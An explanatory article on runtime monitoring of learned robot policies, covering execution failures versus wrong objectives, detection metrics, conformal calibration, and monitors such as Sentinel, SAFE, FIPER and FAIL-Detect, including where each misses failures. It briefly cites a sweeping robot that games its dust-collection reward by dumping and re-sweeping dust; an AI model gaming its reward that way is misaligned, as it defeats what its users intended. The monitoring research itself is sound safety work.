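# Detecting when a robot departs from intended behaviour, using sensors and human feedback

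## What counts as a deviation, and how detection is measured

Many robots now run on a learned policy, a program that turns the robot's observations into actions. Engineers train the policy on recorded demonstrations instead of writing it rule by rule, and they cannot list in advance everything it will do. People who use the robot therefore need a way to notice deviations, meaning any difference between what the robot does and what people intended it to do. Ways to detect a deviation include ordinary sensors, programs that monitor the policy as it runs, and people, who may push the arm aside, take over the controls or wince.

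Suppose an owner tells a one-armed household robot to clear the cups from a table. On Monday the gripper closes beside a cup, and the arm moves to the sink empty and returns for the next one. This is an execution failure, meaning that the attempted action does not produce the intended result. On Tuesday every grasp works, but the robot also clears away a half-full coffee that the owner had put down to answer the door. Here the robot has a wrong objective, and it competently pursues something other than what the owner wants.

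*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a study of whether robot policies recover from their own mistakes, describes an arm that missed a black bowl and carried its empty gripper along the usual route to the plate. Another arm, told to open the top drawer of a cabinet, made a placing motion near the plate. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the textbook example of a wrong objective, a sweeping robot rewarded for the dust it collects. The best strategy under that reward is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), which studies robots that fetch a user's own belongings, reports runs in which the image-matching step chose a look-alike and the robot handled the wrong object. In other runs, the robot approached the right object but failed at a tight grasp.

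*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures on how often each happens. It tested two vision-language-action models, which are policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions, on 90 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions. One annotator labelled every instruction that had produced at least one failure. For both models, in 72% of these instructions the robot went for the wrong thing, such as the middle bowl in the image instead of the middle bowl on the table, or a can instead of the milk. In 22 to 23%, it reached the right target but misjudged how far or how hard to move. Judged by behaviour alone, choosing the wrong bowl is a wrong objective, but it comes from misreading the instruction or image, not from a badly chosen reward. Because there was only one annotator and all the instructions were unfamiliar,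 the 72% is a poor guide to robots in general.

The benchmark could count the wrong bowl as a failure because the instruction names the right one. No success test had been written for the half-full coffee, so a table with no cups on it passes. Most robot studies therefore measure execution failures and only those wrong objectives that their success tests catch. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) similarly criticises existing monitors, which typically define failure by physical outcomes or trajectories and leave out human assumptions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), warns that unsafe behaviour can persist in attempts that nominally succeed.

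### What each signal can register

Cameras show which objects are present and where they are, while proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own joints, gripper and motion, is better at showing when something changed. A reading that the gripper closed too far, for example, gives little clue about what slipped out of it. *ProTracer* (2026) tested a system that diagnoses failures with each of the two inputs removed in turn. The full system placed the start of a failure within half a second in 71% of cases and named the type of failure correctly in 73%. Without proprioception, the timing figure fell to 31%, though failure detection stayed at 98%. Without camera images, accuracy on the type of failure fell to 15%.

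Force and touch sensors register contact, such as a jammed part or a hand pushing on the arm. For policies that fit parts together, *AugInsert* (2024) found that removing force readings cut success most under many of the variations tested, while removing vision made little difference. The experiment tested control rather than monitoring, but a monitor looking for a jam presumably needs the same readings. Microphones also help, since connectors click and grippers make a noise when they move. In *M2R2* (2025), a system for dividing recordings of robot assembly into separate actions, audio brought the detection of boundaries between actions to 80%.

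A monitor can detect deviations from the policy's own outputs, without extra hardware. Many current policies draw their actions at random from a learned distribution, so a monitor can sample a batch of candidate actions and measure how much they disagree. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this with a monitor named FIPER, which uses entropy, a measure of how thinly the candidates spread over the possible positions. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right produces widely separated candidates even when it is in no difficulty. FIPER combines the entropy with a novelty score, computed from the policy's internal encoding of its observations, and raises an alarm only when both are high. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that refines each action in small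 steps, and scores how far those steps stray from the pattern in the demonstrations. Such scores can miss an error that the policy makes consistently. If every candidate action heads for the half-full coffee, the candidates agree and the entropy is low.

Of the signals covered here, only human input can convey the intention itself. Bobu and colleagues describe how a robot works from joint angles, images and object positions, while a person judges the result by what matters to them, which the robot's variables may not include. Human input takes many forms. Kwon and colleagues used one written sentence per task, such as an instruction to move further down between the first and second seconds, and converted it into a brief adjustment of the arm's motion. A push on the arm can also serve as input if the robot can treat it as evidence about its objective. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse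 Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person watch a robot and stop each run when it became unsafe. A more cautious observer stops runs sooner, so a warning system built from those labels will also warn sooner.

### Novelty and failure are different targets

Monitors that detect unfamiliar situations are popular because they don't need recorded failures. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the model's training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. An OOD situation doesn't always lead to failure, as robots sometimes succeed and sometimes fail in both familiar and unfamiliar situations.

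| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar situation** | A white mug like those in the training data reaches the sink | The same mug in the same place slips, because the gripper closed slightly too high |
| **Unfamiliar situation** | A green glass, a colour absent from the training data, reaches the sink | A wine glass, a shape absent from the training data, topples when the gripper touches its stem |

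Benign novelty is a situation or movement that is absent from the training data but does not endanger the task or anyone nearby. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues, 2018) notes that "not all anomalies represent failures".

Römer and colleagues divided their test rollouts, each a single attempt at a task from start to end, into the same four groups. In one simulated task, an arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colour. It succeeded in 89 of 100 rollouts with blocks and boxes as in training, and in 171 of 300 (57%) with different block sizes and box positions. A detector that recognised the altered scenes perfectly would therefore raise an alarm on 171 successful rollouts and miss 11 failures. Failures in familiar scenes were more common in a stacking task, at 40% of 200 rollouts. A novelty score can still detect such a failure if the scene becomes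 unfamiliar partway through, for example when a block falls over. However, one novelty detector in their comparison raised an alarm on about three quarters of all successful rollouts.

### Scores, thresholds and rates

A monitor is a program that watches a running robot and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. To evaluate one, researchers compare its alarms with the outcomes of rollouts already known to have failed or succeeded. The table shows 100 invented rollouts, 20 failed and 80 successful, grouped by the highest score each reached. The last three columns show the results of setting the threshold at the bottom of that row's band.

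| Highest score in rollout | Failures | Successes | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1.00 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 0.738 |
| 0.50–0.74 | 5 | 6 | 75% | 10% | 0.825 |
| 0.25–0.49 | 4 | 32 | 95% | 50% | 0.725 |
| 0.00–0.24 | 1 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 0.500 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the monitor raises an alarm on 15 of the 20 failures, a detection rate (or true positive rate) of 75%. It also raises an alarm on 8 of the 80 successes, so its false-alarm rate is 10% and its true negative rate is 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the true negative rate, which is 0.825 in this case. Plain accuracy would overrate a monitor that never raises an alarm. Such a monitor would be right about 80 of these 100 rollouts, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

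AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If a pair in the same band counts as half, the failure scores higher in 1,409 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC measures how well the score ranks rollouts, but it doesn't help in choosing the threshold that a working monitor needs.

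Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can also differ widely in the errors they make. Römer and colleagues tried FIPER with several ways of setting its thresholds, two of which had a balanced accuracy of 0.78. One detected 72% of failures and raised false alarms on 16% of successes, while the other detected 91% with false alarms on 35%. Which is preferable depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a needless stop, but balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally.

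None of these measures depends on how common failure is, but the share of alarms that are false does. Suppose the monitor with the 0.50 threshold is used on a robot that fails in 2% of rollouts. In 1,000 rollouts, the monitor catches 15 of the 20 failures and raises 98 false alarms, so 87% of its alarms are false. Gupta and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms overload operators and lower their trust in the robot.

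Timing also matters, because an alarm that comes after a failure cannot prevent it. Detection time is when the first correct alarm comes, measured as a fraction of the longest rollout or of the time allowed. A monitor can achieve a low detection time by raising an alarm immediately on every rollout, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes. Römer and colleagues therefore proposed timestep-wise accuracy, in which the credit for a detected failure shrinks from one towards zero as the alarm comes later. FIPER's score drops from 0.78 to 0.65 on this measure, and its alarms arrive on average 30% of the way through the time allowed.

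### Conformal calibration

A threshold chosen by eye may not suit the next robot. Conformal calibration instead sets the threshold from successful rollouts alone, which avoids the expense of recording failures that may damage the equipment. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) is a standard tutorial on the general method, which is justified by a short argument about ranks.

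Collect *n* successful rollouts, note the highest score in each, and sort these scores from lowest to highest. Now let the robot complete one more successful rollout. If it arises under the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the enlarged list. Statisticians call such scores exchangeable. The chance that the new score is no higher than the *k*-th of the old ones is then *k*/(*n* + 1), or more if there are ties. With the threshold at the *k*-th score, a false alarm happens only if the new score exceeds it, so

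P(false alarm) ≤ 1 − *k*/(*n* + 1).

To hold this at or below a chosen rate α, *k* must be at least (*n* + 1)(1 − α). The smallest whole number that will do is

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A larger *k* would also satisfy the bound, but it would raise the threshold and make the monitor less sensitive for no reason.

With *n* = 19 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 scores. A new rollout causes a false alarm only if it scores highest of all twenty, which has a 1 in 20 chance. With 18 rollouts, the formula gives the 19th of 18 scores, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate. Likewise, Römer and colleagues had ten calibration rollouts for each of their two real-robot tasks, which cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, although they used settings as low as 1%.

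The "+ 1" matters in small samples. With ten rollouts and α = 0.10, the uncorrected 90% quantile is the ninth score, and the true chance of a false alarm is 2 in 11, or 18%. The formula gives the tenth score instead, which lowers that chance to 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected quantile, so it describes its error level as approximate. Many monitors also replace the single threshold with a curve that changes over the rollout, because scores tend to vary with the stage of the task. *SAFE* (2025) builds this curve by adding a margin to the average score of successful rollouts at each moment, and the bound again covers the whole rollout.

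All of this assumes that new rollouts resemble the calibration ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that this holds only approximately when a monitor calibrated on some tasks is used on others. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave as other ways the assumption can fail. FIPER's results suggest how large the problem is. The version with false alarms on 16% of successes used a conformal threshold with α between 1% and 10%. The most likely explanation is that most of the test rollouts came from deliberately altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same rollouts to train and calibrate the novelty score, which their proof does not strictly allow.

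Even under ideal conditions, the bound holds only on average over the calibration sets that one might have drawn. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) found that many individual predictors exceeded the target although the average met it. In the example with 19 rollouts, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% whenever all 19 scores fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95 to the 19th power, or 38%. With more calibration rollouts, the true rate varies less from one calibration set to another.

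The bound also covers only false alarms, not missed failures. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that a conformal guarantee holds for any score, even random noise. After calibration on 19 rollouts, a monitor that produced random numbers would keep its average false-alarm rate to 5%, but it would also detect only 5% of failures. The calibration set can also reflect a wrong objective, because someone has to decide which rollouts were successes. If the test is an empty table, the rollout in which the robot disposed of the coffee counts as a success, and the threshold rises, if necessary, so that the monitor does not flag it.

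Calibrating on failures bounds the share of failures missed instead of the false-alarm rate. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the rank argument to unsafe cases and bounds the share that occur without an alert. A bound of ε needs about 1/ε unsafe cases, or about twenty for 5%. Feldman and colleagues take their unsafe cases from runs that the observer stopped, and their system warns when the robot comes within a calibrated distance of a state in which the observer stopped a run. Luo and colleagues measured a low false-alarm rate on a driver-warning system and a grasping robot, but in Feldman's system the rate depends on the choice of distance measure, and a poor choice makes the region of suspected danger larger than necessary.

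## Sentinel and SAFE: monitors that watch a policy's actions and internal states

A conformal threshold limits false alarms for any score, but how many failures a monitor catches depends on how good its score is. Sentinel and SAFE both take their scores from the policy itself. Sentinel computes its score from the actions the policy plans. SAFE applies a small classifier, trained on successes and failures from several tasks at once, to the policy's internal states as it produces those actions. Neither monitor needs an extra sensor, but both depend on the policy whose mistakes they are meant to catch.

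### Comparing one plan with the next

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built Sentinel for diffusion policies, which produce actions by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps. Such a policy plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few, and plans again from the latest camera images. In one of their tasks, it plans 16 steps and carries out four. The first plan covers steps 1 to 16 and the next covers steps 5 to 20, so they overlap on steps 5 to 16. The two plans should agree about those 12 steps if the scene develops much as it did in training, but they may disagree if a grasp has slipped or the policy is switching back and forth between two routes.

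Two single plans make a poor comparison because the policy draws each of them at random. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans every time, between 32 and 256 depending on the task, and measures how far the new batch differs from the old one. Agia and colleagues call this part of the monitor STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. They tried several distances, with similar results. One is the maximum mean discrepancy,

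D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new),

where S is the average similarity between plans drawn from the two batches in brackets. The similarity of two plans *x* and *y* is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/β). It equals 1 for identical plans and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that depends on the constant β.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Two plans have a similarity of 1 if they pass on the same side and 0 if they pass on opposite sides. If half of each batch goes left and half goes right, D = ½ + ½ − 2 × ½ = 0, because the mix of plans hasn't changed, even though two plans picked at random would disagree half the time. If the whole old batch goes left and the whole new batch goes right, D = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0 = 2, and something has probably gone wrong.

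If the old batch is evenly split and the new one all goes right, D = ½ + 1 − 2 × ½ = ½, even though the policy has only settled on a route. Römer and colleagues criticise STAC for this and plot an example in which its score rises when the policy chooses between alternatives. Their own monitor, FIPER, uses entropy, which would fall at such a moment because the candidates now bunch together.

Sentinel adds up the distances as the rollout proceeds and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. Summing lets it detect mild jitter that never produces one large jump. It also simplifies calibration, because the distances are never negative and so the sum never decreases. A successful rollout that ends below the threshold was therefore never above it, so the final sum from each calibration rollout is enough to bound false alarms over the whole rollout.

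The drawback is that longer rollouts accumulate larger sums. A successful robot can stop once it finishes, while a failing one continues until time runs out, so the sum may partly measure elapsed time. Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sums over a short recent window. The totals could be more accurate, but they raised alarms much later and did best on tasks where failed rollouts lasted far longer than successful ones. Römer and colleagues concluded that such scores detect failures mainly by their length.

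### Why Sentinel also needs a video judge

STAC compares a policy's successive plans only with each other and doesn't consider the task. The distances between plans therefore stay small when a policy steadily lays a blanket beside the box it should cover, or when it has stalled and keeps planning to stay where it is.

For these failures, Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images or video in words. It receives frames from the robot's camera, sampled about once per second, with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. They prompted it to write its own questions about how the robot and the objects have moved, answer them, and finish with either "ok" or "failure". They queried it twice per rollout. GPT-4o, one of the models they used, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to catch a collision but may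 be fast enough to detect that a robot is stuck. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the VLM does.

In the simulated test of the blanket case, two robot arms had to cover a white box. When the box was moved beyond the positions in the demonstrations, the policy's success rate fell from 98% to 3%. STAC detected only 12% of the failures across both conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, voting over three versions of the prompt, detected 85%, and the two together detected 88%. The false-alarm rate was 7% for each alone and 11% for the pair.

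Erratic failures and failures of task progress can overlap, because a policy heading for the wrong result can also behave erratically. Agia and colleagues assign erratic failures to STAC and describe failures of task progress as undetectable by it. Yet STAC still caught 65% of failures on a box-closing task that they altered to produce failures of task progress.

### The box-closing test

In the main simulated test, two mobile robot arms fold in the lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar boxes and in 41% when Agia and colleagues changed the box's size. Each table cell gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate. The last row shows results for an ordinary novelty detector. It uses CLIP, a popular image model, to compare camera images with those from successful rollouts.

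| Monitor | Familiar boxes | Resized boxes | All rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC alone | 100% / 6% | 99% / 7% | 99% / 6% |
| GPT-4o on video | 100% / 11% | 69% / 5% | 77% / 9% |
| Sentinel (either part) | 100% / 14% | 100% / 10% | 100% / 13% |
| Image novelty (CLIP) | 100% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 32% |

The novelty detector raised an alarm on every successful rollout with a resized box, while STAC did so on 7% and missed almost no failures. This is good evidence that a score based on actions can tolerate benign novelty, at least when the failures are erratic, as they mostly were here. It is weaker evidence for STAC in particular, because a score based on how well the diffusion model could reconstruct its own actions, compared over time, reached 95% accuracy against STAC's 96%. But comparing batches mattered, since a version that compared individual plans raised false alarms on 73%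 of the successes with resized boxes.

Adding the VLM made the monitor worse on this test. Detection rose by one percentage point, but false alarms roughly doubled from 6% to 13%, and overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The combined monitor raises an alarm when either part does, so its false-alarm rate could have been as high as the sum of the two parts' rates, 6% + 9% = 15%. The actual rate of 13% is close to that maximum, which means the two parts mostly raised false alarms on different rollouts.

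The VLM helped more in the other box-closing test, where the policy could not succeed under the altered conditions. Adding it raised detection from 65% to 96% and false alarms from 3% to 14%. Whether to include it therefore depends on which failures the people deploying the robot expect, and they rarely know that in advance.

STAC can also detect fewer failures when the policy replans more often to react faster. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, STAC detected 95% of failures when the policy carried out eight steps between plans, 78% with four and 61% with two. Little changes in the scene over two steps, so even a failing policy produces similar plans.

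### Ten rollouts on a real robot

Agia and colleagues then tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot pushing a chair under a table, using 10 successful and 10 failed rollouts. STAC detected eight of the failures and raised one false alarm. The VLM detected nine and raised no false alarms. Together they detected all 10 failures, with one false alarm.

Both rates are uncertain because each comes from only ten trials. At the 95% confidence level, ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 70%, and one false alarm in ten successes is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

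The threshold also came from only 10 successful rollouts. Agia and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of those rollouts' scores but, as with FIPER's real-robot tasks, 10 rollouts cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. The 50 rollouts they used for each simulated task are enough to guarantee 5%. Neither guarantee covers the VLM or the combined monitor.

They also chose the calibration rollouts by hand. They excluded rollouts in which the robot closed the box but damaged its lids, or succeeded with a lot of jitter, because these would have taught the monitor to treat such behaviour as normal. Recorded human demonstrations did not work as a substitute for rollouts. A policy drifts into situations that its demonstrators never visited, so thresholds set on demonstrations led to many more false alarms.

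Sentinel detects failures as they unfold, which Agia and colleagues list as a limitation, and they do not claim to predict failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes Sentinel, describes its monitoring methods more ambitiously, as detecting "impending failures". On the chair task, the alarm came an average of 9.6 seconds into a failed rollout. Whether that is early enough depends on what damage the robot could have done by then.

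### SAFE: reading a model's hidden states

Sentinel needs successful rollouts of each task it monitors. This suits a policy that does one job, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) may receive an instruction that nobody has tried before. *SAFE* tests whether one monitor, trained on failures from some tasks, can detect failures in others.

A VLA passes its camera images and instruction through many layers of computation. SAFE takes the hidden states from the last layer, which are the lists of numbers that the model is about to convert into actions, and condenses them into a single list **e** for each planning step. A small neural network *g* turns this into a number, and a squashing function σ keeps the number between 0 and 1. The failure score after *t* steps is the running total

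s(*t*) = σ(g(**e**₁)) + σ(g(**e**₂)) + … + σ(g(**e**ₜ)).

Training adjusts *g* to push this total towards its maximum, *t*, on failed rollouts and towards zero on successful ones. A second version has a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single score between 0 and 1 instead of a sum. Both versions are tiny compared with a VLA. Training usually takes less than a minute, and running one adds less than a millisecond per step. By contrast, a consistency check requires sampling ten candidate actions instead of one, which made one of the tested VLAs 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

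Each label applies to a whole rollout, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. However, this means the normal opening of a failed rollout is also labelled as failure. Training on these labels rewards the monitor for warning early, but also for relying on anything in the opening scene that happens to correlate with failure.

SAFE was tested on three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, using LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten household tasks. Each VLA ran each task 50 times. Three tasks were held out at random, and SAFE was trained on 60% of the rollouts from the other seven, or 210 rollouts for each VLA. It was also tested with a reproduction of π0 on a second benchmark, SimplerEnv, using four tasks for each of two robots, with one task per robot held out. The real-robot test used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with three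 tasks held out.

LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, so a monitor could separate successes from failures perfectly just by tracking elapsed time. To remove this clue, SAFE's main comparison scores all rollouts of a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

The table gives the AUROC of the summing version of SAFE. Random guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the best result of any competing method on the unseen tasks.

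| Policy and setting | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Best alternative, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

SAFE scored 0.78 on unseen tasks, averaged over the four simulated settings, compared with 0.74 for the best single alternative. That alternative involved no training and compared hidden states directly with stored ones from successes and failures. Its score suggests that much of the useful information is in the hidden states rather than the classifier.

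On the real robot, SAFE worked well on tasks included in its training but scored only 0.64 on new ones. That was 0.04 above the best alternative, a lead smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.06 across different choices of held-out tasks. This is a weak result for a method meant to monitor real robots on unfamiliar tasks.

### What carries over between tasks

SAFE starts from a two-dimensional plot of π0-FAST's hidden states, in which failures from different LIBERO tasks cluster in one region, called a "failure zone". The paper interprets this as a sign that the model encodes something general about success and failure.

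SAFE may transfer between tasks by picking up signs that a robot is flailing or stuck, more than by measuring how well the task is going in general. In the paper's own analysis, π0-FAST mostly fails on LIBERO by moving erratically until the arm reaches odd positions outside the camera's view, and such failures would look alike on any task. OpenVLA more often freezes or shakes on the spot, and its failures formed many small clusters instead of one zone. On the real robot, where the tasks were more varied, the plot showed no clear separation.

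SAFE could also gain by recognising hard tasks. Using π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step, before the robot could have made a mistake, so something in the scene or instruction must have indicated the outcome. If some tasks fail more often than others, a score that picks out the harder ones will look good on a test that mixes tasks. In the real-robot set, every task had as many failures as successes, so recognising the task could not help, which may account for part of the drop to 0.64. But task recognition cannot explain all of SAFE's performance. It still scored 0.85 on SimplerEnv, where each robot had only one unseen task and recognising that task could not help rank its rollouts.

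The false-alarm guarantee didn't hold reliably on unseen tasks either. The developers had calibrated the thresholds on successful runs of seen tasks. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level in two of the five settings and was higher in the other three.

### Monitors that need no failures

SAFE's real-robot dataset contained 390 failed rollouts, but the next failure might still be unlike any of them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful rollouts.

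Its best score, logpZO, uses a flow, a neural network that learns a smooth transformation from one cloud of points to another. Xu and colleagues trained the flow to map observations from successful demonstrations, consisting of processed camera images and the robot's own state, onto a bell-shaped cloud centred on zero. At runtime, the monitor maps each new observation **o** to a point **z** and uses the squared distance from the centre, ‖**z**‖², as its score. The cloud's density is proportional to exp(−‖**z**‖²/2), so points farther from the centre are less probable. Computing the probability of **o** itself would require a running estimate of how much the transformation stretches space, which is difficult when an observation has many dimensions.

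The score amounts to a novelty detector, with the usual weakness. Xu and colleagues tested it and eight other scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. If the best of the nine scores is used for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages overstate the accuracy to expect in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which score will be best. logpZO was the most dependable score, ranking in the top three in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons.

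logpZO was also faster, taking about 0.04 seconds to compute each score, while STAC with 256 sampled plans took 1.45 seconds. In these simulations, STAC's alarms typically came after an average successful rollout would have finished, which fits the suspicion that its running total partly measures duration.

The changed conditions on the real robot caused more trouble. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white and grey cleaning towels used in the demonstrations with a green one. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most of the scores they tried raised far too many false alarms, sometimes flagging nearly every success. Recalibrating the thresholds on successes in the changed setting helped, but someone must first notice the change and collect those successful rollouts, and by then an alarm about novelty is of little use.

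Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these false alarms may have been justified, because the robot was often slow or jerky when it succeeded in an unfamiliar setting. They may be right, but the monitor's purpose would then be to detect poor movement as well as task failure. If the robot moves jerkily but still folds the towel, that is an execution problem only if the owner cares how the robot folds.

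FIPER, from Römer and colleagues, tries to reduce such alarms by also using the policy's actions. It computes a novelty score with two neural networks. One has random, fixed settings, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. Their outputs match on familiar observations but tend to diverge on unfamiliar ones, because the second network wasn't trained on them. The novelty score is the size of this difference. FIPER sums the novelty score and the entropy of the actions separately over a short recent window, then compares each sum with its threshold.

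Sentinel raises an alarm when any one of its parts does, while FIPER requires both of its scores to agree. When Römer and colleagues let either of FIPER's scores trigger the alarm, its detection rate rose from 91% to 100%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 35% to 95%. Requiring agreement can never produce more false alarms than the score with fewer false alarms would produce alone, but it misses every failure that either score misses.

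Averaged over five tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. FIPER's entropy score alone reached 0.74, and its novelty score alone reached 0.67. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

Such comparisons also depend heavily on the set-up, as the results for STAC show. On the block-pushing task, Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 0.90 for STAC, but Römer and colleagues obtained 0.71 with data from the same study. The most likely reason is that Römer and colleagues replaced the running total with a window and selected settings that reward early alarms. On the chair task, they obtained 0.88, compared with 0.85 originally.

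### Does a monitor inherit the policy's blind spots?

A monitor that relies on a policy's own outputs can miss an error that the policy makes consistently, such as heading for the wrong bowl. The monitors in this section vary in how prone they are to this problem.

STAC is the most vulnerable, as the blanket test showed. SAFE found similar evidence when it tested STAC with ten sampled plans instead of 256. STAC's AUROC on unseen LIBERO tasks was 0.85 for π0-FAST but only 0.48 for π0, no better than guessing. Of the two models, only π0-FAST fails mostly through unstable actions on LIBERO. A consistency score appears to work when a policy fails erratically, which depends partly on the policy's design and training.

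FIPER also monitors the scene, but only through the policy's own image encoder, which condenses camera images into numbers. Römer and colleagues chose this deliberately, because if a change in the wallpaper doesn't affect the encoder's output, the policy won't react to it and an alarm would be pointless. But the encoder can also discard details that matter. If it was trained for grasping cups, it may lose whatever distinguishes a full cup from an empty one, and no novelty score computed afterwards can recover that information. Even if the encoder does register the unfamiliar contents, FIPER may not raise an alarm if the policy reaches for the cup with high confidence.

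logpZO doesn't consult the planned actions, so a confident policy cannot silence it. Xu and colleagues found a different gap. Their learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, and neglected the camera images. A gripper that closes at the usual moment around the wrong object would look normal to such a score.

SAFE has a better defence because the labels in its training data come from outside the policy. If a VLA's hidden states differ at all between reaching for the right bowl and the wrong one, a classifier with enough labelled examples could learn to use the difference. It is not yet clear whether this happens in practice. *SAFE* illustrates only execution failures, namely missed grasps, failed insertions, frozen arms and dropped objects. It also reports that some rollouts looked fine to a human annotator until time ran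 out, and suggests that these failures are hard for any detector. Kwon and colleagues found that robots given unfamiliar instructions mostly failed by going for the wrong thing, so the untested wrong-target failures could well be the more common ones.

The fairest way to test whether monitors inherit a policy's blind spots would be to compare monitors with and without access to the policy on the same failures. The blanket task comes close to this. STAC, which uses only the policy's plans, detected 12% of failures, while the VLM, which uses only the video and the task description, detected 85%. Agia and colleagues chose the conditions to produce steady failures, so these results don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use. A monitor without access to the policy can also make errors of its own. GPT-4o, which did well on the boxes, raised false alarms on 95% of successful rollouts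 with the blanket.

A judge that is independent of the policy still depends on the instructions it is given. Agia and colleagues had to describe each task in detail, and for the box they specified which lids to fold and in what order. If a VLM's prompt leaves out the half-full coffee, the VLM has the same gap as a success test that leaves it out.

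## BotFails: telling harmless novelty from failure

A different towel made most of Xu and colleagues' novelty scores raise far too many false alarms. A more accurate novelty detector would not have helped, because the towel was new. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches rather than the unfamiliar inputs it flags.

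### What a perfect novelty detector misses

Guérin and colleagues make their argument with image classifiers, which are simpler than robots because every image has a right answer. They define a classifier's scope as the set of images it classifies correctly. An ideal monitor would accept every image in the scope and reject all others. An ideal OOD detector would accept every familiar image and reject all others, so it would reject unfamiliar images that the classifier gets right and accept familiar ones that it gets wrong.

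It is also hard to say where unfamiliarity begins. One network correctly classified 93.7% of a standard set of small photographs. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, and at four times the original brightness it fell to 37.9%. If photographs at double brightness count as OOD, a perfect OOD detector rejects about four correct answers for every wrong one among them.

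To measure how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three standard image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images and tested two networks on every pairing, making 54 tests. Three of the nine sets showed new kinds of object, three had altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to make a network fail. The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that was never wrong about novelty and count how many of the network's errors it caught. In the tests with new kinds of object, this detector missed a median of more than 7% of the errors. It missed a larger share in the other tests.

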